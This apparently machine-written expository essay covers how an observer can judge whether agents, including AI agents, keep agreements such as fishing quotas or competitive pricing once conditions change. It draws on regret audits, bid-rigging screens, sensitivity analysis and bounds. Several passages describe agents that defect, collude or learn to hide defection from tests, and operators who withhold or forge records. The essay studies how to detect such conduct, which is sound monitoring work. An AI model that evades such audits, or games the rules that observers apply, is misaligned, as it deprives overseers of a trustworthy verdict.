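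Because the measure looks H steps ahead, it can count delayed effects that the pricing audit ignores, such as a smaller fish stock next month. Nobody can observe what the modified policy would have earned, but Bowling and Elelimy reply that it can be estimated if the agent acts partly at random, using the same kind of weighting as in the audit. This becomes difficult over long horizons. If the agent takes each of the modified policy's actions with a probability of 0.1, it will follow that policy for ten steps in a row only once in ten billion attempts, on average.

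Another objection is that a modified policy would have led the agent into different worlds. Bowling and Elelimy accept this and interpret regret as how much the agent would have preferred the modification in the worlds it actually encountered. The set of modifications determines how demanding the standard is. The seller that charged 5 in both boom and slump has no regret compared with any fixed price, but it has regret compared with a policy that responds to demand.

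### Bidding tests that need no cost estimate

Governments often award construction contracts to the lowest bidder. A firm's costs vary between contracts, so a test for noncompetitive bidding that assumes a fixed cost is of little use. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) develops tests that allow costs and information to change in almost any way.

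The test looks for bids that a firm could profitably have raised. Suppose a firm bids $1 million in each of 100 auctions and wins 20. If no rival bid was within 1 percent of its own, it could have bid 1 percent more, still won all 20 and earned another $200,000, whatever its costs. If the higher bid would have lost it one contract, its revenue would have fallen from $20 million to $19.19 million. Raising its bids would then have been worthwhile only if building the lost project would have cost more than $810,000. In general, if raising all bids by a small percentage loses the firm a smaller percentage of its contracts, it earns more revenue for less work. A competing firm should not systematically miss such gains.

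*Data Driven Regulation* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, applied this idea to about 78,000 auctions held by Japan's infrastructure ministry between 2001 and 2006. Losing bids just above the winning bid were surprisingly rare, so firms could have raised their bids with little risk of losing. The paper proves that no pattern of costs or private information would make this consistent with competition. One possible reason for the gap is that cartels choose the winner in advance and the other members bid safely above the winner's bid.

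Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms in these data. In three, the gap disappeared after the investigation began. The fourth group, which supplied pre-stressed concrete, at first denied the charges and seems to have gone on colluding for some time. The gap's disappearance in the other three also makes it unlikely that firms' habit of rounding their bids caused it, since an investigation would not have changed that habit.

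Chassang and colleagues call these tests "safe" because competitive firms pass them. This requires leaving much suspicious behaviour unflagged, so a pass is weak evidence of compliance. In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024) studied how firms responded to an intervention meant to stop bid-rigging. In an earlier draft, they report that the treated firms' bids passed the test they used after the intervention, but other evidence suggested that the firms were still colluding and had learned to conceal it. Chassang and colleagues argue that safe tests are still useful, because a cartel that has to pass them has fewer ways to discipline its members.

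The 2025 audit paper points out that the procurement tests require every firm's bids and a known rule for choosing the winner, while the pricing audit needs only one seller's records. But the procurement tests let costs vary from one auction to the next. Failing either one may not be enough for a court. Chassang and Kawai (2025) explain in *Collusion in Public Procurement* that suspicious bids alone often give no grounds for legal action in the United States.

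### Why low regret does not show compliance in a commons

The pricing audit would give a regulator the wrong result on the lake, because keeping the agreement there produces high regret. Suppose the stock is full, growth has fallen to 1.5 and all five agents take their agreed 6.67 tons. With the others' catches fixed, any one of them could have taken 73.33 tons that month, so each has a regret of 66.67 tons and would fail the audit. An agent that emptied the lake by taking all 73.33 tons would have no regret, so it would pass.

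Counting future catches helps only if an agent catches more in the long run by holding back. As shown earlier, this is true while the other agents keep the agreement, except in the final month, but not if they continue to take 10 tons after growth slows. The profit that agents give up by cooperating is evidence against them in a market, but not in the fishery, where they agreed to give it up.

An observer could instead measure regret by the agreement's objective, as how much better the group would have done if the agent had acted differently. The agent that emptied the lake would then have high regret, and those that took 6.67 tons would have none. But the agent's own records do not show how its catch affected the others' future harvests. To calculate that, the observer again needs a model of how the fish population grows and how the other agents respond.

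## How wrong the environment model must be to reverse a verdict

Most verdicts in the earlier examples depend on a number the observer had to estimate, such as how fast the fish grow or what a unit costs to make. In a sensitivity analysis, the observer keeps the best estimate as the baseline, varies one assumption, and reports the break-even error at which the verdict flips. The same idea applies to assumptions that aren't single numbers. *A Negative Correlation Strategy for Bracketing in Difference-in-Differences* (2020) describes the aim as measuring how badly a key assumption must fail before the conclusion reverses.

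### Growth in the fishery

With the lake full and growth estimated at 1.5, a catch of 8 tons is 1.33 above the baseline. To find the growth factor g that would make it compliant, the observer sets the baseline formula, 20(1 − 1/g), equal to the catch:

20(1 − 1/g) = 8, so 1/g = 0.6 and g = 1.67

The break-even error is therefore 0.17, or 11 percent of the estimate. For any catch h below 20 tons, the same steps give g = 20/(20 − h).

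| Catch | Growth factor that would justify it | Break-even error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.54 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 20 | none | none |

No growth factor justifies 20 tons, because five such catches would leave no fish to reproduce.

A verdict that clears an agent has a break-even error too. A catch of 6.5 tons passes at g = 1.5 but would fail if growth were below 1.48. Agents that comply exactly are always this close to the limit, so an observer who acted on every small excess would accuse many honest ones. Ignoring any excess up to 0.5 tons protects them but also makes accusations easier to overturn. The agent that took 8 tons would then be cleared if growth were 1.6, so the break-even error for that verdict falls from 0.17 to 0.1.

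### Cost in the two-seller market

For the two sellers charging 5.5, the break-even error of 0.75 given earlier follows from the best-reply price, (10 + 2c + r)/4, where c is the unit cost and r is the rival's price. In equilibrium both charge the same price p, so

4p = 10 + 2c + p, which gives p = (10 + 2c)/3

Each extra unit of cost therefore raises the equilibrium price by 2/3. At a cost of 2.5, both sellers charge 0.5 more than the equilibrium price. The true cost would have to be 0.75 higher (0.5 ÷ 2/3), or 3.25, to clear them both of overcharging.

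This calculation assumes that the observer has underestimated both sellers' costs by the same amount. If the observer is wrong about only one seller's cost, that seller's equilibrium price rises by 8/15 per unit of cost, so its true cost would have to be 3.44 to justify a price of 5.5. The rival's equilibrium price would then be 5.13, so the rival would still be charging too much.

### Judging whether the error is plausible

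A break-even error means little until the observer compares it with the errors they are likely to make. Measurement error is the easiest to check. If monthly growth has a standard deviation of 0.58, as in the earlier example, a six-month average has a standard error of 0.24. That is larger than the break-even error of 0.17, so chance alone could easily account for the verdict against the agent that took 8 tons. The observer would need about 49 months of data for 0.17 to equal two standard errors. If the standard deviation were only 0.1, six months would be more than enough.

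Past forecasts are another guide. If an observer forecast a seller's cost in 40 earlier quarters and missed by more than 0.75 only once, such errors are rare, at least in ordinary times. But if the verdict concerns a sudden shortage of materials, the relevant forecasts are those made during earlier shortages, and there may be only two or three.

The observer can also look at similar sellers. If their costs range from 2.2 to 2.9, a cost of 3.25 would need a specific explanation, such as older machinery, which an inspector could confirm or rule out. The battery study instead compared the hidden cost needed to explain its result with the uncertainty in its own cost estimates.

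Some break-even errors are hard to judge until they are converted to familiar units. *Bayesian Sensitivity Analyses for Policy Evaluation with Difference-in-Differences* (2025) found that one estimate for supermarket sales would lose significance at a parameter value of −0.46. At that value, sales without the policy would have been about 58 percent higher than the comparison predicted, and someone who knows the trade can judge whether that is plausible.

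*Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (2020) uses measured variables to judge how important unmeasured ones are likely to be. In one dataset, the conclusion that a treatment had no negative effect on average could fail if an unmeasured factor shifted people's probability of receiving the treatment by 0.037. Omitting the variable for whether a person is Black typically shifted that probability by about one and a half times as much, so the paper describes the conclusion as fragile. An observer of the two sellers could similarly drop wages from the cost estimate. If the estimate moved by 0.9, an unknown cost as important as wages could reverse the verdict.

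### When the comparison agents might have diverged

Comparing an agent with its peers requires no estimate of growth or cost, but it relies on parallel trends. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, allow limited violations of this assumption.

Let δ be the change a compliant suspect would have made minus the change its peers made. Parallel trends means that δ = 0. Nobody can observe δ after conditions change, but the observer can see the corresponding gaps in earlier months if the suspect was complying then. Let D be the largest of those gaps, ignoring its sign. The assumption is that

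|δ| ≤ M × D

where the observer chooses M. The suspect's true excess is the difference-in-differences estimate minus δ, so it lies between the estimate minus MD and the estimate plus MD. The break-even value of M is the size of the estimate divided by D.

Suppose the suspect and its peers on the lake changed their catches as follows, in tons:

| | Suspect's change | Peers' change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
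| Month 1 to 2 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Month 2 to 3 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Month 3 to 4 | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| After growth falls | −2.0 | −3.3 | +1.3 |

Here D is 0.4 tons and the estimated excess is 1.3 tons. With M = 1, the true excess is between 0.9 and 1.7 tons, and with M = 2 it is between 0.5 and 2.1 tons. The verdict holds unless M reaches 3.25, that is, unless a compliant suspect would have diverged from its peers more than three times as far as it ever had before.

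The range widens over time because each month can add a new gap to the earlier ones. Three months after the change, the allowance is 3MD. If the estimate is still 1.3, the break-even M is only 1.08.

In a 2022 draft re-examining a French tax cut, Rambachan and Roth call M = 1 a natural starting point when the periods before and after the change are about equally long. France cut value-added tax on sit-down restaurants from 19.6 to 5.5 percent in July 2009, and an earlier study had compared restaurants' profits with those of other service firms. With M = 1, profits rose by between 7 and 36 percent in the first year. The break-even M was about 2. But Rambachan and Roth warn that the 2009 recession may have made restaurants diverge from other firms more than in previous years. An observer judging an agent's adaptation always has this problem, because the comparison is needed only when conditions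 have changed.

The method fails completely when past behaviour varied too little. If all five agents took exactly 10 tons every month, D is zero and the range has no width, whatever M is. But in the earlier example where the agreement gave the suspect a larger share than its peers, full compliance produced a gap of 3.33 tons as soon as growth fell.

In *Beyond Pretrends*, Leavitt (2026) objects that the method also ignores how far the peers depart from their own past. Leavitt would compare the peers' latest change with other predictions of what the suspect would have done, including the suspect's own earlier changes. In the table, the largest disagreement is 3.8 tons, between the peers' fall of 3.3 and the suspect's rise of 0.5 in the first month. If the error could be that large, the excess could be anywhere between −2.5 and 5.1 tons.

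This is too strict if the observer has independent evidence that growth fell, because a compliant suspect would then have changed its behaviour. Without that evidence, Leavitt's point is strong. The peers may have cut their catches for reasons of their own, and the verdict depends entirely on whether they were right to do so.

Rambachan and Roth suggest another restriction for cases where the groups were already drifting apart. It assumes that the drift continues with at most a limited change in its slope. This assumption can reverse a result. One study had found that women were less likely to be employed if their states had required school districts to bargain with teachers' unions. Women's employment in those states had already been falling, and when Rambachan and Roth assumed that it would have kept falling at the same rate, the estimated effect became positive.

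### Errors that occur together

Varying one assumption at a time can make a verdict look safer than it is. In the two-seller example, write a for the level of demand, which the observer puts at 10. The equilibrium price is then (a + 2c)/3. A cost error of 0.75 alone would justify a price of 5.5, as would a demand error of 1.5 alone. But so would an error of 0.5 in each. The combinations that just reverse the verdict satisfy

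demand error + 2 × cost error = 1.5

Economists call such a boundary a breakdown frontier. With more inputs, smaller errors in each can reverse the verdict. If a verdict depends additively on five estimates, and a 20 percent error in any one would reverse it, then 4 percent errors in all five would also reverse it if they all push in the same direction. Independent errors would usually partly offset one another, but a boom that raises both wages and demand could lead an observer to underestimate both.

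### What a confidence interval leaves out

Suppose the observer estimates the sellers' cost from 400 invoices. The average is 2.5 and the standard error is 0.05, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 2.6. The break-even cost of 3.25 is 15 standard errors away, so sampling error is very unlikely to reverse the verdict. But if the invoices leave out delivery, which costs 0.80 a unit, the true cost is 3.30 and the sellers have done nothing wrong. Collecting more invoices would narrow the interval without correcting this omission.

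The standard error measures sampling error, which comes from the observer's limited data. The missing delivery cost is model error, which a confidence interval normally doesn't account for. Peysakhovich and colleagues used 1,000 simulated bids from a two-bidder auction to predict revenue under other rules, and the sampling error was small. They then allowed each bidder's choices to be slightly worse than optimal, or the model of the bidders' payoffs to be slightly wrong, by an amount worth 0.01 to a bidder, which is 4 percent of the winner's average gain. The range of possible revenues became far wider than the sampling error.

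A bidder that changes its bid by Δ loses only about Δ²/2. Every bid can therefore be off by 0.14 with a loss of 0.01, in an auction with average revenue of 0.33.

Some intervals account for both kinds of error. *HonestDiD*, the software for Rambachan and Roth's method, includes an example about Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. When states expanded Medicaid in 2014, the share of low-income childless adults with insurance rose by between 2.4 and 6.7 percentage points if M is 0.5. If M is 2, the same data give an interval from −0.1 to 8.8, which is wider only because the analyst trusts the comparison less.

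An observer can't vary a factor that their model leaves out. Someone who judged California's power plants without knowing about emission permits could have tried every plausible gas price and still missed a cost of over $210 per megawatt-hour. Varying the total cost is safer than varying its parts, because a break-even error of 0.75 then applies whatever the source of the missing cost.

Analysing errors in the cost estimate won't reveal a missing constraint. Suppose a shortage of materials limits each seller to 4.5 units, and customers who find a seller sold out go without. A price of 5.5 is then an equilibrium even at a cost of 2.5, because a lower price would attract only customers the seller couldn't serve. A model that omits the shortage would miss this even with the correct cost.

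Statisticians sometimes ask instead how influential an unknown factor would have to be to overturn a result. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) calculates that, to reduce one estimated effect to zero, a factor would need to explain 8.76 percent of the remaining variation in outcomes and be comparably related to who received the treatment. The observer still has to decide whether such a factor is likely to exist.

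### When the agent has influenced the data

The observer may have estimated the environment from data that the agents' own conduct shaped. In the earlier cartel example, an observer who assumes that two sellers charging 5.5 are competing will infer a cost of 3.25, which is exactly the break-even cost here. Using those prices to check whether a cost of 3.25 is plausible would seem to confirm it, but only because the observer has assumed that the sellers are innocent. The observer needs evidence from elsewhere, such as invoices or the costs of sellers in other markets.

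On the lake, one agent's secret overfishing can lead the observer to misjudge the others. In the earlier example where the observer sees only the stock, the extra catch could make the growth factor look like 1.425 instead of 1.5. The baseline would then fall to 5.96 tons, and the four agents that took their agreed 6.67 tons would appear to be overfishing too.

Overfishing just before a change can hide overfishing after it, but it also raises D. Suppose the suspect in the table hears in month 4 that growth is about to fall and takes an extra ton that month. The estimated excess drops from 1.3 to 0.3, while the gap between months 3 and 4 grows from 0.1 to 1.1.

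Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, deals with this by varying both assumptions at once. For each amount of the month-4 catch that the observer attributes to advance knowledge, there is a different break-even M:

| Catch due to advance knowledge | Estimated excess | Largest earlier gap | Break-even M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.27 |
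| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 3.25 |

Fenaroli uses the date of the announcement to decide which row is realistic, since gaps from before it cannot reflect advance knowledge. One application is Medicare's prescription drug coverage, which became law in December 2003 but began in January 2006, so patients had two years to postpone purchases. Allowing for this postponement made it easier to overturn the finding that coverage raised drug spending, but the finding still held under a divergence as large as the worst one before the change.

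### Placebo changes and positive controls

An observer can also test a whole method by applying it to cases where the answer is known. In a placebo test, the observer picks an agent that is known to have complied, or a date when nothing happened, and runs every step as if investigating a real suspect. The method should find no defection. Suppose 19 placebo tests on the lake give apparent excesses between −0.6 and 0.9 tons. The suspect's estimated excess of 1.3 tons is larger than all of them. If one placebo test had given 1.5 tons, the suspect's 1.3 would be weak evidence of defection, even if no one could say which assumption was wrong.

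Placebo tests on dates from calm periods don't test the model of the new conditions. The winter check on California's electricity prices had this weakness. A better placebo is an earlier disturbance of the same kind, such as a previous heatwave during which inspectors on the boats confirmed that everyone kept to the agreement.

A method that never flags defection would pass every placebo test, so the observer also needs positive controls, known cases of defection that the method should detect. The battery study used both, with unrelated batteries as the placebo and batteries under one owner as the positive control.

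With AI agents, an operator can create a positive control by instructing a copy of an agent to overfish by 1.3 tons in a simulated lake and letting the others respond. Adding 1.3 tons to an honest agent's record would be a poor control, because real overfishing also shrinks the stock and may change what the other agents do. If the others partly imitate the copy and the method reports an excess of only 0.5 tons, then the method understates defection when agents imitate one another, by roughly 0.8 tons in this test.

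## Bounding what a compliant agent could have done

When several descriptions of the environment fit the data, an observer can report the baseline that each one implies instead of choosing one. Economists call this partial identification. As the textbook chapter *Bounds Estimation* explains, Charles Manski showed that weaker but more credible assumptions often produce a range of estimates, and argued that a range is better than "precisely estimated nonsense".

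1. List every environment that fits the data and the assumptions the observer is willing to defend.
2. Compute the compliant conduct in each one.
3. Report the lowest and highest results.

Suppose the observer of the lake knows only that the growth factor g lies between 1.4 and 1.6. By the formula 20(1 − 1/g), a compliant agent would take between 5.7 and 7.5 tons from a full lake. The observer can therefore judge a catch of 8 tons excessive without knowing the exact growth factor. If g could be as high as 1.8, a compliant agent might take up to 8.9 tons, and the observer could no longer tell whether 8 tons is excessive, because it is excessive only if g is below 1.67.

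The limits of the range are estimates too. If the upper limit of 1.6 has a standard error of 0.05, growth could plausibly be as high as 1.7. The highest compliant catch would then be 8.2 tons, so a catch of 8 tons might have been compliant after all.

When several quantities are unknown, the observer has to consider only combinations that fit the data. Suppose two sellers were competing at a price of 4 before their unit cost rose by 1.5. The observer has no sales figures and knows only that the level of demand, a, is between 9 and 11. The equilibrium price is (a + 2c)/3, so a price of 4 means that a + 2c was 12, and the old cost c was between 0.5 and 1.5. If the observer varies demand and cost independently within these ranges, the new competitive price could be anywhere from 4.33 to 5.67. But high demand fits the old price only if costs were low, and every combination that fits it gives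 a new price of exactly 5. Varying them independently would therefore wrongly accept a price of 5.5 as competitive.

### Robust multi-agent counterfactual prediction

Peysakhovich and colleagues designed a way to compute such ranges when the rules of a game change. The analyst has a record of actions under the old rules and wants to predict an outcome, such as an auction's revenue, under the new ones. They turn this problem into a game that nobody actually plays, which they call a revelation game. Its equilibria are the predictions.

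Each recorded action becomes a player in the revelation game. The player reports its type (the private preferences behind the action) and the action it would take under the new rules. The analyst calculates two regrets. The first is how much more the player could have earned under the old rules with a different action, if its reported type is true. The second is how much more it could earn under the new rules by changing its reported action. The player's loss is the larger regret.

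If the usual assumptions hold, the only equilibrium is for every player to report its true type and new action. To relax the assumptions, the analyst accepts any set of reports in which no loss exceeds a small number ε. This allows for small mistakes by the agents and small errors in the analyst's model of their payoffs. The lowest value of the outcome among these ε-equilibria is the pessimistic prediction, and the highest is the optimistic prediction.

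In the earlier auction example, a bidder that values the item at 60 should raise its bid from 30 to 60 when the rule changes. If ε is 1, a bidder with a value of 46 or 74 would also lose no more than 1 by bidding 30 under the old rule. Under the new rule, a bidder can miss its best bid by up to 14 and lose no more than 1, if its rival's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The baseline for this bidder runs from about 32 to 88, so a new bid of 45 is not evidence of collusion.

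The two kinds of error also add up when the analyst predicts revenue. In the pessimistic case, bidders bid too much under the old rules, which leads the analyst to overestimate their values, and then bid too little under the new ones. At the error of 0.01 mentioned earlier, the two effects together can reduce expected revenue by more than half.

Some ranges are wide even when ε is zero. Peysakhovich and colleagues simulated an auction with a reserve price of 0.5, below which the seller refuses to sell. Bidders with values under 0.5 never win anything, so we can infer only that their values are below 0.5. If the seller abolished the reserve, expected revenue could be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.54, depending on whether those bidders value the item at almost nothing or almost 0.5. More bids from the same auction would not narrow this range. Predictions for a higher reserve are much more precise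 because they depend on bidders whose values can be inferred from their bids.

The school-choice experiments have a similar problem. Three students all prefer school A to B and B to C. Each gets 5 units of benefit from a first choice, 4 from a second and 0 from a third. Under the Boston mechanism, which fills as many first choices as possible before it considers second choices, some students list B first to avoid the risk of ending up at C. They would submit the same lists if they really preferred B, so an evaluator can't tell from the lists which school they should choose if the district switches to letting students pick in random order. If both A and B are available, a student who listed B for tactical reasons should choose A, while one who prefers B should choose B.

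The switch's effect on welfare is uncertain for the same reason. If all three students have the same preferences, the total benefit is 9 under either system. If one really prefers B, the Boston mechanism gives a total of 10, and picking in random order gives 9.67 on average.

Peysakhovich and colleagues prove that computing the exact limits is NP-hard, even with only two recorded actions and one possible type for each, so no known method is fast for every large case. They therefore use an approximation in which the players take turns. At each turn, a player considers the others' current reports and, from the reports that would keep its own loss within ε, chooses the one that moves the outcome furthest in the desired direction. If the process settles, the result is an ε-equilibrium that no single player can make more extreme (except possibly with a report whose loss is exactly ε). But it may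 never settle, and a more extreme equilibrium may exist elsewhere. The computed range can therefore be too narrow, and an observer who relies on it could wrongly accuse a compliant agent.

### Allowing for whatever the agents knew

The range also depends on what the agents knew, which the observer often can't see. Suppose the demand level *a* in the two-seller market is equally likely to be 8, 10, 12 or 14, and the unit cost is 2.5. If competing sellers know *a*, they charge (*a* + 5)/3. When *a* is 12, that is 5.67, so a price of 6 looks excessive. But competing sellers whose forecasts can't distinguish 12 from 14 expect 13 on average, so they charge 6.

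This excuse holds only if the same sellers also charge 6 when demand is 14, although informed sellers would charge 6.33. If they charge 6 at one level and 6.33 at the other, they can tell the two apart. In general, correct forecasts from partial information have the same average as the truth and are no more spread out, which statisticians call a mean-preserving contraction. Competing sellers' prices in this market therefore average 5.33 over time, however much the sellers know. An average of 5.67 over many periods would need another explanation.

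*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the American apartment rents in Calder-Wang and Kim's study. It uses Bayes correlated equilibrium, which the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris developed. This is a pattern of conditions and actions in which no agent could gain by acting differently, given what its own action implies about the conditions and the other agents' actions. The concept covers every outcome that self-interested agents could reach in a single period, whatever each of them knew.

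Like the earlier conduct test, the method of Calder-Wang and colleagues infers costs from rents, but it finds every cost that would make those rents competitive under some assumption about what the sellers knew. In the example, a price of 6 when demand is 12 is competitive at any cost between about 2 and 5, depending on what the sellers expected. If they knew demand, only a cost of 3 fits. The January 2026 abstract distinguishes a "gray zone" of prices that better information could explain from prices that sellers could sustain only by threatening to punish one another.

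A November 2026 abstract on Igami's website gives preliminary estimates. Under the weakest assumption about what landlords knew, information sharing alone can explain the rise in rents that followed the software. If landlords in the affected neighbourhoods had complete information, the test suggests that they may not have each maximized their own profit. The conclusion therefore depends on what landlords knew, which rents and occupancy don't reveal. Existing conduct tests assume complete information, according to the abstract, so Calder-Wang and Kim's finding in favour of joint profit maximization fits the second result and does not rule out the first.

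Theory gives some support to the innocent explanation. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, model sellers that leave their pricing to the same software developer. When the software can use information about rivals, each seller's price responds more strongly to changes in its own and its rivals' demand, and prices become more correlated. Closely matched prices are therefore weak evidence of collusion, as with the Australian batteries. None of these estimates can settle whether landlords may lawfully pool their data at all.

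### Relaxing the assumed distribution

Models also assume a distribution for things nobody observes, such as tastes or hidden costs. Researchers often choose a distribution because it makes the calculations easy. Christensen and Connault (2023), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, calculate how much a prediction can change if the true distribution is close but not identical to the assumed one.

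1. Choose a benchmark distribution F*.
2. Allow every distribution F whose divergence from F* is at most δ.
3. For each F, find the model parameters that fit the data.
4. Report the smallest and largest predictions from these combinations.

One measure of divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under F of the logarithm of F's density divided by F*'s. It has the same value whether costs are in dollars or thousands of dollars. Step 2 allows infinitely many distributions, but Christensen and Connault show that, for given parameters, the search reduces to finding a limited set of numbers. In the simplest case, with no data to fit, the largest possible average of a quantity k is the minimum over η > 0 of

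η log E*[exp(k/η)] + ηδ

where E* is the average under the benchmark. If k has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this equals the benchmark average plus σ√(2δ).

Suppose an observer studies many markets like the two-seller one and assumes that unit costs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With δ = 0.01, the true average cost could be 0.07 higher, which would raise the average competitive price by 0.05. An average price of 5.5 would be justified only if the average cost were 0.75 higher, which requires a δ of about 1.1.

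Real models can be far more sensitive than this, because a new distribution also changes which parameters fit the data. In a 2021 draft, Christensen and Connault re-examined a well-known model of when to replace bus engines. Under the usual distribution, cutting maintenance costs by 10 percent was worth about 73 units to the operator. At δ = 0.01 the value ranged from 44.6 to 105.4, and at δ = 1 it ranged from near zero to 160.5. When graphed, the distributions at δ = 0.01 look almost the same as the usual one, but the estimated cost of replacing an engine was 7.3 at the bottom of the δ = 0.01 range and 13.4 at the top, compared with 10.2 under the usual distribution.

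The draft's other application concerns the marriage-market benefit of finishing college for American women. An earlier study had found that this benefit rose from negative to positive between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1960s. At δ = 0.01, the range included zero for every birth year, so the data no longer showed whether the benefit had changed sign. Christensen and Connault then required the distribution of unobserved tastes to treat different types of husband more symmetrically. This cut the width of the ranges by about two thirds, and the increase reappeared at δ = 0.01. In Christensen and Connault's (2023) *Supplement to “Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness”*, these narrower ranges still support an increase once sampling error is included.

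The method also applies to agents that respond to one another. In a 2019 draft, Christensen and Connault describe it for two firms deciding whether to enter a market before and after a new tax. The observer wants to know how likely it is that only one will enter. The firms' unobserved profits may not follow the normal distribution that researchers usually assume, and sometimes either firm could be the one to enter. The method allows for both problems without listing every equilibrium, because it needs only those that produce the smallest and largest predictions.

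### What makes a range narrower

Ranges are often wide because the old conditions never tested the behaviour that matters under the new ones. Suppose the agents on the lake always leave 50 tons and the lake always refills to its limit of 100. This shows only that g is at least 2, so a compliant share could be anywhere from 10 tons to almost 20. Years more of the same record would not narrow this range, but if the agents leave 30 tons in a single month and these grow to 66, the observer knows that g is 2.2 and the share is 10.9 tons.

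The agents' incentives also matter. Peysakhovich and colleagues compared two voting rules and got very different ranges, although honesty is the best policy under both. When the group adopts the median of the stated preferences, someone with an extreme view can exaggerate and lose almost nothing, because the median rarely changes. Under the other rule, every statement affects how much the person pays, so false statements cost more.

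A log of an agent's information can remove much of the uncertainty about what it knew. If a seller's log shows a forecast of exactly 12, the competitive price is 5.67 and a price of 6 is too high. If the log shows that the forecast could not distinguish 12 from 14, a price of 6 is compliant. The seller has to make the log before it sets its price, because afterwards it could invent a forecast that justifies the price.

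An observer can also run a deliberate test. On the lake, the agents could agree to fish less for one month so that inspectors can measure how fast a known stock grows. If the inspectors find that g is between 1.45 and 1.55, the compliant catch is between 6.2 and 7.1 tons, and they can judge the 8-ton catch, previously undecided, to be excessive. The agents would give up some fish that month, but could catch some of them later.

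Adding assumptions takes less work than collecting data, but the verdict then depends on whether the assumptions are true. Peysakhovich and colleagues found that their limits on bidders' possible values mattered a great deal, because looser limits let the method assign some bidders implausibly high values. An observer should therefore show the range with and without each assumption that has a large effect.

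### Deciding when the conduct lies inside the range

Suppose growth could be anywhere from 1.4 to 1.8 and an agent takes 8 tons. A cautious observer acts only on conduct outside the range these growth values allow, so it leaves this agent alone. If the true growth value is between 1.4 and 1.8, this rule never punishes a compliant agent. But an agent that knows the rule can always take the most it allows. If growth is actually 1.5 and all five agents take 8.9 tons each, they leave about 56 tons, which grow to only 83.

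Another approach is to minimize the expected cost of mistakes. Let q be the probability that the agent defected, F the cost of punishing a compliant agent and M the cost of missing a defection. Punishing has an expected cost of (1 − q)F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of qM. Punishing is therefore cheaper when

q > F/(F + M)

If every growth factor between 1.4 and 1.8 is equally likely, the chance that it is below 1.67, and so that 8 tons is excessive, is two thirds. The observer could also require the agent's operator to supply the missing growth data. Suppose this costs 4 units and always settles the question. The expected costs are then:

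| False alarm (F) | Missed defection (M) | Punish | Do nothing | Require data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 30 | 3.3 | 20 | 4 |
| 30 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 4 |

Doing nothing is best when a false alarm would do great harm and a missed defection would do little, as in the first row. Punishing is best in the second row, where a missed defection does three times as much harm as a false alarm. When both mistakes would do great harm, requiring data is best, and it can be worthwhile even if the data might not settle the question. If the data settle it only half the time in the third row, and the observer punishes the other half, the expected loss is 4 + 10/2 = 9, which is still less than 10.

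The weakness of this approach is that it requires the probability q, while the data only show that growth lies somewhere in the range. But if the observer knows that nearly all the agents comply and can measure growth accurately, a catch of 8 tons is evidence that growth is about 1.67. Punishing beats doing nothing when q exceeds 0.91 in the first row, 0.25 in the second and 0.5 in the third, so an observer who knows only that q is between 0.4 and 0.8 can still decide the first two cases but not the third.

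Authorities sometimes act without a verdict, as in the RealPage settlement. Doane, Froeb and colleagues point out that no court found a violation and that we still don't know whether the software raised rents. They argue that the remedies deserve closer scrutiny if it raised them only a little. In terms of the table, limiting the software's use of competitors' data does harm if the data mainly helped landlords follow demand. The limit may also make later rents easier to judge, because shared information could explain less of any increase.

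Requiring data works only if the operator has a reason to provide it. If the observer punishes only conduct outside the range, an operator will withhold records that would narrow the range to its disadvantage. The observer can reverse this incentive by judging agents against the lowest baseline, 5.7 tons, unless their operators produce evidence. An operator whose records show growth of 1.7 will then hand them over, because they show that a catch of 8 tons was compliant. If penalties rise with the size of the excess, an operator whose records show growth of 1.5 will also hand them over, because they reduce the apparent excess from 2.3 tons to 1.3. The rule is unfair to an operator that could not measure growth, and inspectors must be able to check the records for forgery.
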